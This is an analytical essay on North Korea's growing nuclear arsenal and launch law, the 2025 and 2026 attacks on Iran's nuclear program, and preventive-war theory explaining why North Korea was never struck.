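Nobody outside the country knows how well the warheads work, either. North Korea's last announced nuclear test was in September 2017. Photographs from November 2026 show what analysts identified as the Hwasan-31, a small standardized warhead for battlefield use, according to ABP Live's *Kim Jong Un Visits Nuclear Facilities*. A photograph of a casing doesn't prove the device inside would explode, but no government could plan an attack assuming it wouldn't.

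### Plants and missiles

Factories are easier to find than warheads, but North Korea has been adding factories. Reuters' *North Korea’s Kim calls for ‘exponential’ nuclear expansion after inspecting new plant* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Kim visited a newly operational plant for nuclear material and called for an "exponential" expansion of the arsenal. He claimed that capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to ANI's *Kim Jong Un Vows Exponential Nuclear Arsenal Expansion* (2026). Outside experts thought the plant was probably a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon. In November he toured two more production sites, one new and one being expanded, at locations state media did not disclose. WPXI's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, an Associated Press story, adds that South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young,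 said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities every day.

Kim has reason to exaggerate, and Chung did not publish his evidence, but some of the growth is visible from outside. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November that North Korea was expanding its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. On December 3, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported satellite images of a large new facility under construction beside the main reactor. Bombing Yongbyon would therefore still slow the program, but it would leave the existing warheads and any enrichment plants elsewhere intact.

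North Korea's missiles have changed more than its factories. It already had mobile launchers and some solid-fuel missiles by 2017, and it has since built solid-fuel ICBMs that crews can launch from vehicles. They can store the first of these, the Hwasong-18, ready to fire. A newer one, the Hwasong-19, climbed about 7,700 kilometers in an October 2024 test, which suggests it could reach the United States. In October 2025 North Korea displayed the larger Hwasong-20, which might one day carry several warheads for different targets, but no full flight test has proven this. There is still no public evidence that a North Korean warhead would survive re-entry on a normal ICBM path.

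North Korea also wants to put nuclear weapons at sea. In 2023 it launched a submarine that it said could fire nuclear missiles, and in 2025 it showed a nuclear-powered one under construction. A submarine that can stay hidden at sea would be very hard to destroy in a first strike. But the sea-based force is the least advanced part of the arsenal. A few noisy submarines that spend most of their time in known ports would add little to the protection that the trucks on land already provide.

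### The 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on when the country would use nuclear weapons. A 2013 law provided for using them to repel an attack by a hostile nuclear state and to retaliate. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports that the 2022 law also allows North Korea to strike first if it detects an imminent attack with weapons of mass destruction, or an imminent attack of any kind on its leaders or its nuclear command. SpaceWar quotes the leadership clause, which covers "a nuclear or non-nuclear attack".

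The provision that worries military planners most concerns a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leader or cut him off from his forces before he can give orders. Only Kim can decide to use nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to state media quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", which suggests officers carrying out standing orders rather than a computer firing the missiles.

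Nobody can tell whether officers would obey. An officer who has just learned that Kim is dead might prefer to live. Kim also guards his power closely, so he has reason not to let subordinates launch without him. Still, an attacker would be risking several cities on the chance that an officer would disobey. The law also makes a limited strike like the one Trump's advisers discussed in 2017 more dangerous, because a conventional bomb that hit a command post or seemed meant for Kim would meet the law's conditions for a nuclear reply.

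The threat is dangerous for North Korea too. Analysts warned in 2022 that the risk of a catastrophic mistake would rise if Kim handed launch authority to lower-ranking commanders in a crisis. A jammed radio or a false report of his death could look like the start of a decapitation strike.

Kim also wanted the law to rule out bargaining over the weapons. "The utmost significance of legislating nuclear weapons policy is to draw an irretrievable line," he told parliament, according to DW's *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'* (2022). But his government controls parliament and can repeal the law whenever it likes, so the line holds only as long as Kim wants it to.

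### The constitutions of 2023 and 2026

North Korea wrote its nuclear status into its constitution in 2023 and revised the constitution again in March 2026. South Korea released a copy of the revision in May, and North Korea published the text in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The previous version gave the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body, command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*. Article 89 now names the nuclear forces. As chairman, Kim commands them and may delegate the authority to launch a counterstrike to a Nuclear Forces Command.

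In May, AFP's *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) repeated Western reports that the new constitution required an automatic nuclear launch if a foreign attack killed Kim, and linked the change to the attacks on Iran's leaders. The wording it cited comes from the nuclear policy law and matches the 2022 text, so those attacks cannot explain it. *Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, an American website that analyzes North Korea, says the constitution's Article 89 lets Kim delegate authority but does not order anyone to fire. 38 North thinks the article very probably writes down arrangements that had existed for years.

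According to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), the revised text also drops the goal of reunifying Korea and defines South Korea as a separate country. Some South Korean officials found this reassuring, and the South's intelligence service thought the text "significantly toned down hostility". *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (38 North, 2026) points out that it does not call the South a "hostile state" or claim a sea border, although Kim had called for harsher language in 2024. In November, however, Kim justified deploying more battlefield nuclear weapons by saying that North Korea borders "the most dangerous enemy state".

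### Declarations and an unopened letter

In 2026 the United States, South Korea and Japan again called for North Korea's denuclearization, and North Korea again refused. On June 12 the three allies reaffirmed their commitment to complete denuclearization at a meeting in Tokyo. Two days later a North Korean spokesperson called the country's nuclear status "irreversible", according to AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026). The allies' foreign ministers repeated the goal in September and called for dialogue. Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui answered that North Korea was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever", according to Hou's *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan* (2026). Her deputy told the UN General Assembly on September 28 that the status was fixed "both physically and legally", according to Yonhap's *Senior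 NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

Trump meanwhile kept trying to meet Kim. Before a trip to Asia in 2025, he called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power" but got no answer. IBTimes UK's *Trump Touted a 'Very Special Relationship' With Kim Jong Un* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that he telephoned and then had a letter delivered to a North Korean diplomat outside the country's UN mission in New York. The diplomat later returned it unopened. In February 2026 Kim said the two countries could coexist peacefully if Washington accepted his nuclear program, and would otherwise face "eternal confrontation", according to Gândul's *Trump a vrut o întâlnire cu Kim Jong-un în China*.

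Trump went back to Asia in November 2026 for summits in China, including a meeting with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and again offered to meet Kim. Kim visited a ski resort, a sacred mountain and a naval university that week, and Trump flew home on November 19 without seeing him. "There was too many meetings," Trump said, according to AFP (2026).

The Journal reported that American officials had considered several concessions to get the meeting, including a formal end to the Korean War and liaison offices, a first step toward embassies. Another was a joint statement that would neither recognize North Korea as a nuclear state nor demand that it dismantle its weapons at once. In return, North Korea would limit its nuclear and missile tests. The Journal's sources said Kim had set conditions that Washington could not accept. An administration official denied that anyone had tried to arrange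 a meeting, and Lim Eul-chul, a North Korea specialist at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told AFP he doubted that any real behind-the-scenes contact had taken place. Officials could have drafted these proposals without sending them to Pyongyang, so the report is better evidence that Washington considered them than that Kim rejected them.

On November 25, six days after Trump left, Kim toured the two production sites and called for more nuclear weapons. He called the growth of the arsenal "an irreversible reality" and said he would treat any attempt to deny North Korea's nuclear status as a declaration of war. The allies had been denying that status all year. North Korea had also said in 1994 that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, but it did not go to war over those the Security Council imposed from 2006. Lim thought Kim was demanding more in return for talks, which would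 in future be between two nuclear states. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, also saw a possible signal about the kind of arms control talks Kim would accept.

Kim then made a state visit to China on December 1 and 2, the first by a North Korean leader in 44 years. Neither side publicly mentioned denuclearization. The next day, a senior South Korean official argued that this omission did not mean China recognized North Korea as a nuclear state, according to The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026). The official said China had also left the subject out after earlier summits, and in November had joined the United States and Russia in a declaration against nuclear proliferation. The official added that Washington had confirmed it would not recognize North Korea as a nuclear state.

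### Preparing to strike first in a war

South Korea still plans to detect preparations for a North Korean missile attack and destroy the launchers and command posts before the missiles launch. This plan, called Kill Chain, is one of three parts of its strategy against the North's nuclear weapons. The others are a missile defense system, which would try to intercept any missiles that were still launched, and a plan to retaliate against North Korea's leaders. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025 and wants better relations with the North, kept all three in his first defense budget. The United States also threatens to end Kim's government if North Korea uses nuclear weapons.

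Kill Chain is preemptive, so it can be useful even if it doesn't destroy every missile. If North Korea is about to fire 30 missiles and South Korea destroys 20 of them, the attack saves many lives, because the war was coming anyway. A preventive campaign to disarm North Korea would need to meet a much higher standard. The attacker would be starting a war that might never have happened, so it would be responsible for the harm done by the ten missiles it missed. South Korea's preparations therefore don't show that anyone still expects to remove the arsenal by force.

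North Korea cannot easily see that difference, because the same aircraft and missiles would carry out either kind of attack. Kim cited Kill Chain when he presented the 2022 law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*. Both sides now have plans to fire first if they think the other is about to. Solid-fuel missiles make this worse because they shorten the time between the first sign of a launch and the launch itself. South Korea would have to decide on less evidence, and North Korea knows this.

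### Arms control or denuclearization

*A nuclear North Korea requires US and South Korea to rethink strategy* (Reddy, 2026) describes a report in which the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, argues that long-standing American and South Korean assumptions no longer fit a nuclear-armed North Korea. The arsenal's growth since 2019 supports that view, because the demand for complete denuclearization did not slow it.

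Limits on testing look like the most practical place to start. Earthquake sensors and satellites can detect nuclear and long-range missile tests without inspectors, and a ban would leave Kim unsure whether the Hwasong-20 works. A cap on fissile material would do more because it would stop the arsenal from growing, but it would require access to the plants, and outsiders don't know how many there are. Liaison offices could also help, because during the 2017 Guam dispute North Korea had not told Washington which American flights might provoke it.

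The strongest objections come from South Korea. A ban on long-range tests would protect American cities but leave Seoul exposed to the short-range weapons Kim is now multiplying. Han thinks North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to make Washington hesitate before defending the South, and a deal that covered only those missiles could suggest that Americans had already put their own safety first. The South Korean official who spoke after Kim's visit to China said that an agreement ignoring Seoul's position would be hard to sustain, and that even silence about denuclearization could look like connivance.

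Critics of acceptance also fear what Kim would ask for next. Experts told the Associated Press that he wants recognition so he can demand an end to sanctions. Other governments might conclude that a state can leave the NPT, build a bomb and eventually win acceptance. The treaty is already weak, and in May 2026 its members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed document.

These objections apply mainly to formal recognition and sanctions relief, and a test ban need not include either. The compromise statement that American officials reportedly discussed would have avoided both, which may be why Kim had little interest in it. Koh Yu-hwan, a professor emeritus at Dongguk University in Seoul, told AFP that North Korea receives economic and military support from Russia for its part in the Ukraine war, is expanding trade with China and raises money by stealing cryptocurrency.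 With this income and support, Kim can wait for better terms, and each year he waits adds warheads that a later agreement would have to cover.

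## Iran, 2025 and 2026: an attack on a program without a bomb

By June 2025 Iran had material for more bombs than North Korea had after reprocessing its fuel in 2003, but Iran still had to enrich it further and had not built a weapon. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that month, and in February 2026 they went to war with it. North Korea, which has the bomb, has never faced such an attack. Kim Jong Un says his weapons are the reason. He may be right about the present, but the United States also held back in 1994, when North Korea probably had no working weapon, so something else must have protected it then.

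### How close Iran was

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. Trump left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran broke its limits step by step. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025. Most of it was at 5 percent or less, but 440.9 kilograms was at up to 60 percent, which no other country without nuclear weapons has produced. The 60 percent material contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

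Going from 60 percent to weapons grade, about 90 percent, is a short step because centrifuges have already removed nearly all the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 1,900 left, at 60 percent 67, and at 90 percent 11.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for one device in less than a week, but was almost certainly not building a weapon. Iran would still have needed to turn the uranium into metal and build a device around it, and public estimates for that work ranged from several months to more than a year. Iran was probably in or near the zone that Levite and Dalton call the threshold.

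Governments disagree over whether Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran says its program is peaceful. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day. It called the attack "pre-emptive" and said Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a parliamentary briefing reprinted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran Israel conflict* (2025). But neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence suggesting that Iran had decided to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's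 Nuclear Program*.

The 60 percent uranium is suspicious because power reactors need far less and Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses 20 percent. Iran may have made it to use in negotiations, or to keep open the option of building a bomb. Either way, nobody showed that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon, so the Israeli attack was preventive.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed nuclear sites and targeted nuclear scientists and senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel. On June 22, 2025, the United States also struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fordow lies inside a mountain, so American aircraft attacked it with the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed for deeply buried targets. The fighting ended on June 24.

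Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA judged that the attacks had affected an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that contained nuclear material, including the three working enrichment plants. The attacks also hit the plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into the gas used in centrifuges.

Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the program. Within days the BBC reported on a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which found that the American strikes had probably set Iran back only by months. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Trump was closer to the truth about the buildings. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA in November, described the enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged.

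Trump's claim is much weaker if the program includes the uranium. Just before the 2026 war, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was intact, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Diplomats said much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that seemed to have escaped destruction. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, but not what the vehicles carried.

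### What the inspectors lost

Before the attack, IAEA inspectors worked at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They stopped when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them by the end of June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal in September let inspectors back into some undamaged sites, but Iran canceled it in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution on Iranian uranium. In 2026, after the war began, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

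Inspectors track nuclear material through an unbroken record of measurements, seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. The agency no longer has that record for the 440.9 kilograms or for another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote in November 2026 that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, but he had no proof that it had.

The IAEA also does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, but the bombing prevented a visit that inspectors had planned for the next day. Inspectors have not had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they do not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

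North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 without anyone having bombed it. In Iran, the attackers ended the inspections, at least at first, and lost information that would have helped them judge the results of their strikes. SIPRI (2026) argues that the strikes undermined the non-proliferation goal that Israel and the United States gave for them. Iran is also responsible, because it has kept inspectors out since. The United States and its European allies said in November that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning.

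### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on February 26, 2026, with Grossi advising on how to verify a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. They said they wanted to bring about regime change and hit Iran's nuclear and missile programs, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

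*US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026), from the British defense research institute RUSI, judged that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to think Iran was weak enough for air power alone to succeed. But Iran could still do a great deal of damage. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told the House of Commons that by March 17 Iran had fired over 900 missiles and over 3,000 drones across 13 countries (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 17th March 2026*, 2026). Air defenses stopped the vast majority, but the attacks still damaged oil facilities, ports and airports. Iran also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis.

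The new strikes did little visible damage to the nuclear program. The IAEA lists damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water for reactors, and damage to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. Shafaq News reported that the agency's overall assessment of the program had not changed much after three months of war. Bombs could have buried the uranium in the tunnels, but removing it would have required soldiers on the ground or Iran's consent.

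A ceasefire in April wound down the heaviest fighting, and a memorandum in June was supposed to end the war, but the truce collapsed in July. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran will not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war ends and it has guarantees against further attack, and China and Russia support those conditions. On November 12 Trump suggested he did not need a deal. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insisted that month that the enriched uranium would stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

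### Delay and motive

The strongest argument for the attacks is that they interrupted enrichment. Before the 2026 war, Grossi said Iran was not actively enriching uranium, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Nobody can check whether Iran has a hidden enrichment plant. If Grossi's statement is still true, Iran has gone about seventeen months without adding to its stock, which is longer than the leaked assessment seemed to imply. But the assessment estimated how soon Iran could recover, and Iran may have been able to resume sooner and chosen not to.

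The surviving uranium is also less useful than North Korea's plutonium was after 2003. North Korean scientists had already turned the plutonium into metal. Iran's uranium is mostly in a compound with fluorine, and Iran would need centrifuges to enrich it further and a plant to turn it into metal. The strikes damaged Iran's main facilities for this work, but much smaller ones could be enough because the uranium is already enriched to 60 percent. About 42 kilograms of it, less than a tenth of the stock, contains one significant quantity.

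Iranian engineers also still know how to build and run centrifuges. David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, said the day after the American strikes that they could not destroy the knowledge Iran had acquired over decades, or any ambition to use it, according to Westminster Brief's *Middle East*. Israel's attacks on scientists may have reduced Iran's expertise somewhat, but there is no way to measure by how much from public information.

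Critics think the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. The June 2025 strikes started a debate in Iran about the value of staying in the NPT. Both attacks also came during negotiations. Trump's envoy had held five rounds of talks with Iran before the first, and the Geneva meeting took place two days before the second. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that neither inspections nor negotiations had protected the country.

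That doesn't show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. It is still in the NPT and still denies wanting one. The speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said in November that the country needed "sustainable deterrence", according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), but the deterrence he claimed Iran had already achieved was conventional. Iran has also been building a fortified site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Work there began in December 2025, between the two attacks. Based on satellite images, the Institute for Science and International Security thinks the site could be for missiles and cannot rule out a nuclear purpose, according to another Asharq Al-Awsat report. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the country built nuclear sites underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says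 UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The two views are compatible, because the attacks probably made it harder for Iran to build a bomb quickly and also gave more Iranians a reason to want one. The value of the delay therefore depends on how the United States and Israel use it. They could negotiate limits on enrichment, but talks have made no progress. Otherwise they would have to keep bombing whatever Iran rebuilds. When a reporter asked Trump in June 2026 how an agreement could permanently keep Iran from getting a weapon, he answered, "if it's not permanently, we will bomb them", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026).

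That policy is likely to get harder. On November 26 Trump said he would hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz, in any new campaign. The complex is reportedly about 100 meters deep, under granite, and analysts doubt that even the GBU-57 could destroy it completely, according to VTC News (2026). The same report cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans wanted the new Congress to act to end the war. In November the Pentagon put the war's military cost at $48.3 billion. So far the attacks have delayed the program but have not disarmed Iran.

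### The lesson in Pyongyang

North Korea has long argued that Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Saddam Hussein in Iraq would have met different fates if they had had nuclear weapons, according to Mail.ru's summary of a New York Times article. The attack on Iran gave Kim a new example. In a speech to parliament in March 2026, excerpted in The Telegraph India's *Kim Jong un cites US Iran war*, he did not mention Iran by name, but he said American "acts of terror and aggression" around the world justified his arsenal. "I affirm that our nation is no longer a country under threat," he said.

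Kim's speech is better evidence of how he wants to justify his policy than of how he made it. He had been expanding the arsenal since 2019, and he told parliament that this was one of his best decisions. He also claimed that the security it provided had freed resources for the economy. The war let him present a costly policy as farsighted, so he had reason to cite it whatever he privately believed. AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026) reports that in June he called exercising that position the only way to cope with an unpredictable world.

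Some outside observers read the case similarly. CNN's account of the speech, in Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026), says the war reinforces Pyongyang's long-held belief that countries without nuclear weapons are exposed to American power and those with them can deter it. SIPRI concludes that the 2025 war showed how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are to attack by states that have them.

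SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, is wary of going further and treating the bomb as a guarantee against attack. He points to the fighting in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, which are both nuclear-armed. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Iran also fired missiles at Israel, which has an estimated 90 warheads, in both wars. Nuclear weapons didn't prevent these attacks, although none of the attackers was trying to disarm or conquer its opponent. Kim's claim is more plausible if he means only that the bomb protects his government from a war with one of those aims.

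### Other reasons Iran was exposed

The simple explanation, that North Korea has the bomb and Iran doesn't, fits 2026 well. Given North Korea's arsenal and its 2022 law, a campaign that opened by killing its leader could lead to the destruction of several cities. The United States and Israel killed Khamenei without running that risk.

It doesn't explain 1994, when the danger from North Korea's conventional forces was enough to make Perry hold back. Iran could also retaliate with conventional weapons, but its attackers went ahead, and Iran did retaliate on a large scale. Part of the difference is geography. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul from across the border, while most of Iran's missiles and drones had to travel long distances, which gave air defenses time to stop them.

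Iran's nearest equivalent to North Korea's guns near Seoul was Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group on Israel's northern border. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in 2024, and the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) describes Iran's regional alliances as militarily weakened. Hezbollah attacked Israel again in March 2026, but by then Israel had less to fear from it. Iran also went into the war with a weak economy, soon after mass protests. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since 2021, so these weaknesses may help explain why the attacks came when they did.

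Israel's willingness to attack may have mattered even more. It began the 2025 war nine days before the United States joined, and Netanyahu lobbied Trump for the 2026 war. Israel wanted to attack even though it was the ally that Iranian missiles were most likely to hit. South Korea, the ally most exposed to North Korean retaliation, opposed a strike in both 1994 and 2017. No government in Asia has pushed for attacking North Korea the way Israel pushed for attacking Iran.

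China and Russia give North Korea more support than they gave Iran. China has had a defense treaty with North Korea since 1961. Russia signed one in 2024, and North Korean troops have fought for Russia against Ukraine. Both countries backed Iran's conditions on inspections, but neither joined the war. Their support probably makes North Korea safer today, but it is a weaker explanation for why North Korea was not attacked in 1994, when Russia was no longer a reliable protector.

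Not having a bomb therefore made Iran easier to attack, but it did not make an attack inevitable. Kim's lesson also leaves out that a state seeking a bomb has to make the material and build the weapon before it has any nuclear protection. Israel attacked Iran at that stage. North Korea got through it with artillery near Seoul and a neighbor that refused to risk a war, and few other governments could count on either.

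## What closed the military option

North Korea built its bomb without anyone attacking the program, although prominent Americans argued for force in 1994, 2003, 2006 and 2017. The obstacles to an attack changed each time, and an attack on Iran faced fewer of them.

| Case | Stage reached | Known targets | Expected retaliation | Ally's position | Patron's position | Alternative on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
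| North Korea, June 1994 | No test; perhaps plutonium for one or two bombs | Reactor, reprocessing plant, spent fuel in ponds | Artillery on Seoul, possible invasion | South Korea feared a war | China disliked even mild sanctions | Freeze in return for new reactors |
| North Korea, January to June 2003 | Reprocessing fuel for five or six more bombs | Fuel pond and reprocessing plant, until the fuel ran out | Artillery, perhaps one or two bombs | South Korea wanted a promise not to use force | China hosted three-way talks in April | Direct talks, which Washington put off |
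| North Korea, June to October 2006 | New plutonium for six to eight bombs; first test in October | Missile on its pad, reactor, reprocessing plant | Artillery, perhaps a few crude bombs | South Korea likely to oppose any strike | China let UN sanctions pass after the test | Six-country talks, then stalled |
| North Korea, 2017 | Sixth test; about 20 to 60 warheads | Launch sites and factories, few if any warheads | Nuclear attack on South Korea or Japan | South Korea demanded a say | China let UN export bans pass | Long-term pressure, then summits |
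| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium for about ten bombs, short of weapons grade; no weapon | Enrichment plants, Isfahan complex | Missiles | Israel attacked first | China and Russia stayed out | Talks under way |
| Iran, February 2026 | Much the same uranium, location uncertain | Damaged sites, leaders, missile forces | Missiles, drones, closed shipping lanes | Israel lobbied for war | China and Russia stayed out | Talks under way |

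A nuclear program's progress explains less than one might expect about whether a country was attacked. Iran in 2025 had material for more bombs than North Korea had in 1994, and neither had tested a weapon, but only Iran was attacked. The ally's position on an attack fits the outcomes better. But six cases aren't enough to separate the causes, because the country with a willing attacker in its region also had weaker means of retaliation.

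The political scientist Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that South Korea seriously considered its own raid on Yongbyon as early as 1991. Cheney asked South Korean leaders that year not to consider military measures. By 1994, their defense minister was telling Perry that another war would wipe out the country.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

The usual theory of preventive war comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and money, so two governments that agree about who would win should nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail if one of them is about to become stronger. The rising state can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but no higher authority can hold it to the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state attacks because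 "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

In his model a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. War would cost B an amount c, and each year counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ below 1. Next year A can demand a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ), the most that B would give up rather than fight. The best A can offer now is to leave B the whole prize for this one year. B does better by attacking if

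δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

as long as A's later demand falls short of the whole prize.

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to jump from 10 to 50 percent, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war would cost B twice the prize's annual value. War is then worth 7 times that annual value to B and peace at most 3.7 times, so B attacks. If war would instead cost B nine times the annual value, it is worth nothing to B. B would then do better to keep the prize for one year and give way than to attack, even if A took everything from next year on.

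McMaster's argument in 2017 was close to Fearon's, since he feared that a nuclear North Korea would blackmail the United States into abandoning South Korea. But Fearon's model favors the attacker by assuming that a war settles the dispute for good. A strike on Yongbyon would have left the North Korean government in power, with its engineers and a stronger motive to build a bomb.

Fearon also notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength. The Agreed Framework partly did this by freezing the reactor, but it left the spent fuel in North Korea, so the government could regain that strength whenever it decided the deal had failed.

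Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that large, fast shifts in power are dangerous. North Korea underwent such a shift in 2003, when it went in about six months from having plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs to having enough for six or more. The United States did not attack, and Powell's second mechanism may explain why. He argues that a state may choose war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. The United States already kept troops in South Korea to deter an invasion, so deterring a nuclear North Korea added to an existing expense, and a war would have cost far more.

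Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that if everyone can see a state investing in weapons, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with an accomplished fact, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. North Korea's first reprocessing was an accomplished fact of this kind, since the United States learned about it years later from North Korea itself. The theory fits 2003 less well, because North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its plans, and no threat deterred it. It probably doubted that Washington would attack while Seoul was within artillery range and American forces were busy in Iraq.

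Around 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", meaning that it would soon have enough enrichment capacity inside the mountain at Fordow to make an Israeli strike ineffective, even if it had not yet decided to build a bomb. The United States had heavier bombs and therefore more time, and in 2025 it used them on Fordow. North Korea's plutonium was safer than that after 2003, because the United States did not know where it was and so could not target it, even with heavier bombs.

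### Which programs come under attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found statistically that such cases were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or conflicting foreign policy interests, and when the target was highly autocratic. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of model.

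Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states. That is hard to reconcile with Perry's explanation for 1994, and Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. The difference may arise because the study includes strikes that governments seriously considered but never carried out, so a crisis like 1994 would count. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop governments from planning strikes but much to stop them from carrying them out. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show what deterred the United States in 2017.

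*Unfair Fights* reports in its abstract that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely. The gap between the United States and North Korea was enormous, so by that finding North Korea should have been an obvious target. But North Korea could badly hurt an American ally even though it had no chance of winning a war.

Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were easier. Fuhrmann writes that each country's program depended on one main facility, and neither country was close to a bomb. The 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. People still argue about how much it slowed Iraq down. Before attacking the Syrian reactor at al Kibar, which had not started operating, Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb it. In his memoir, Bush wrote that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that an unannounced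 attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Few governments condemned Israel afterward.

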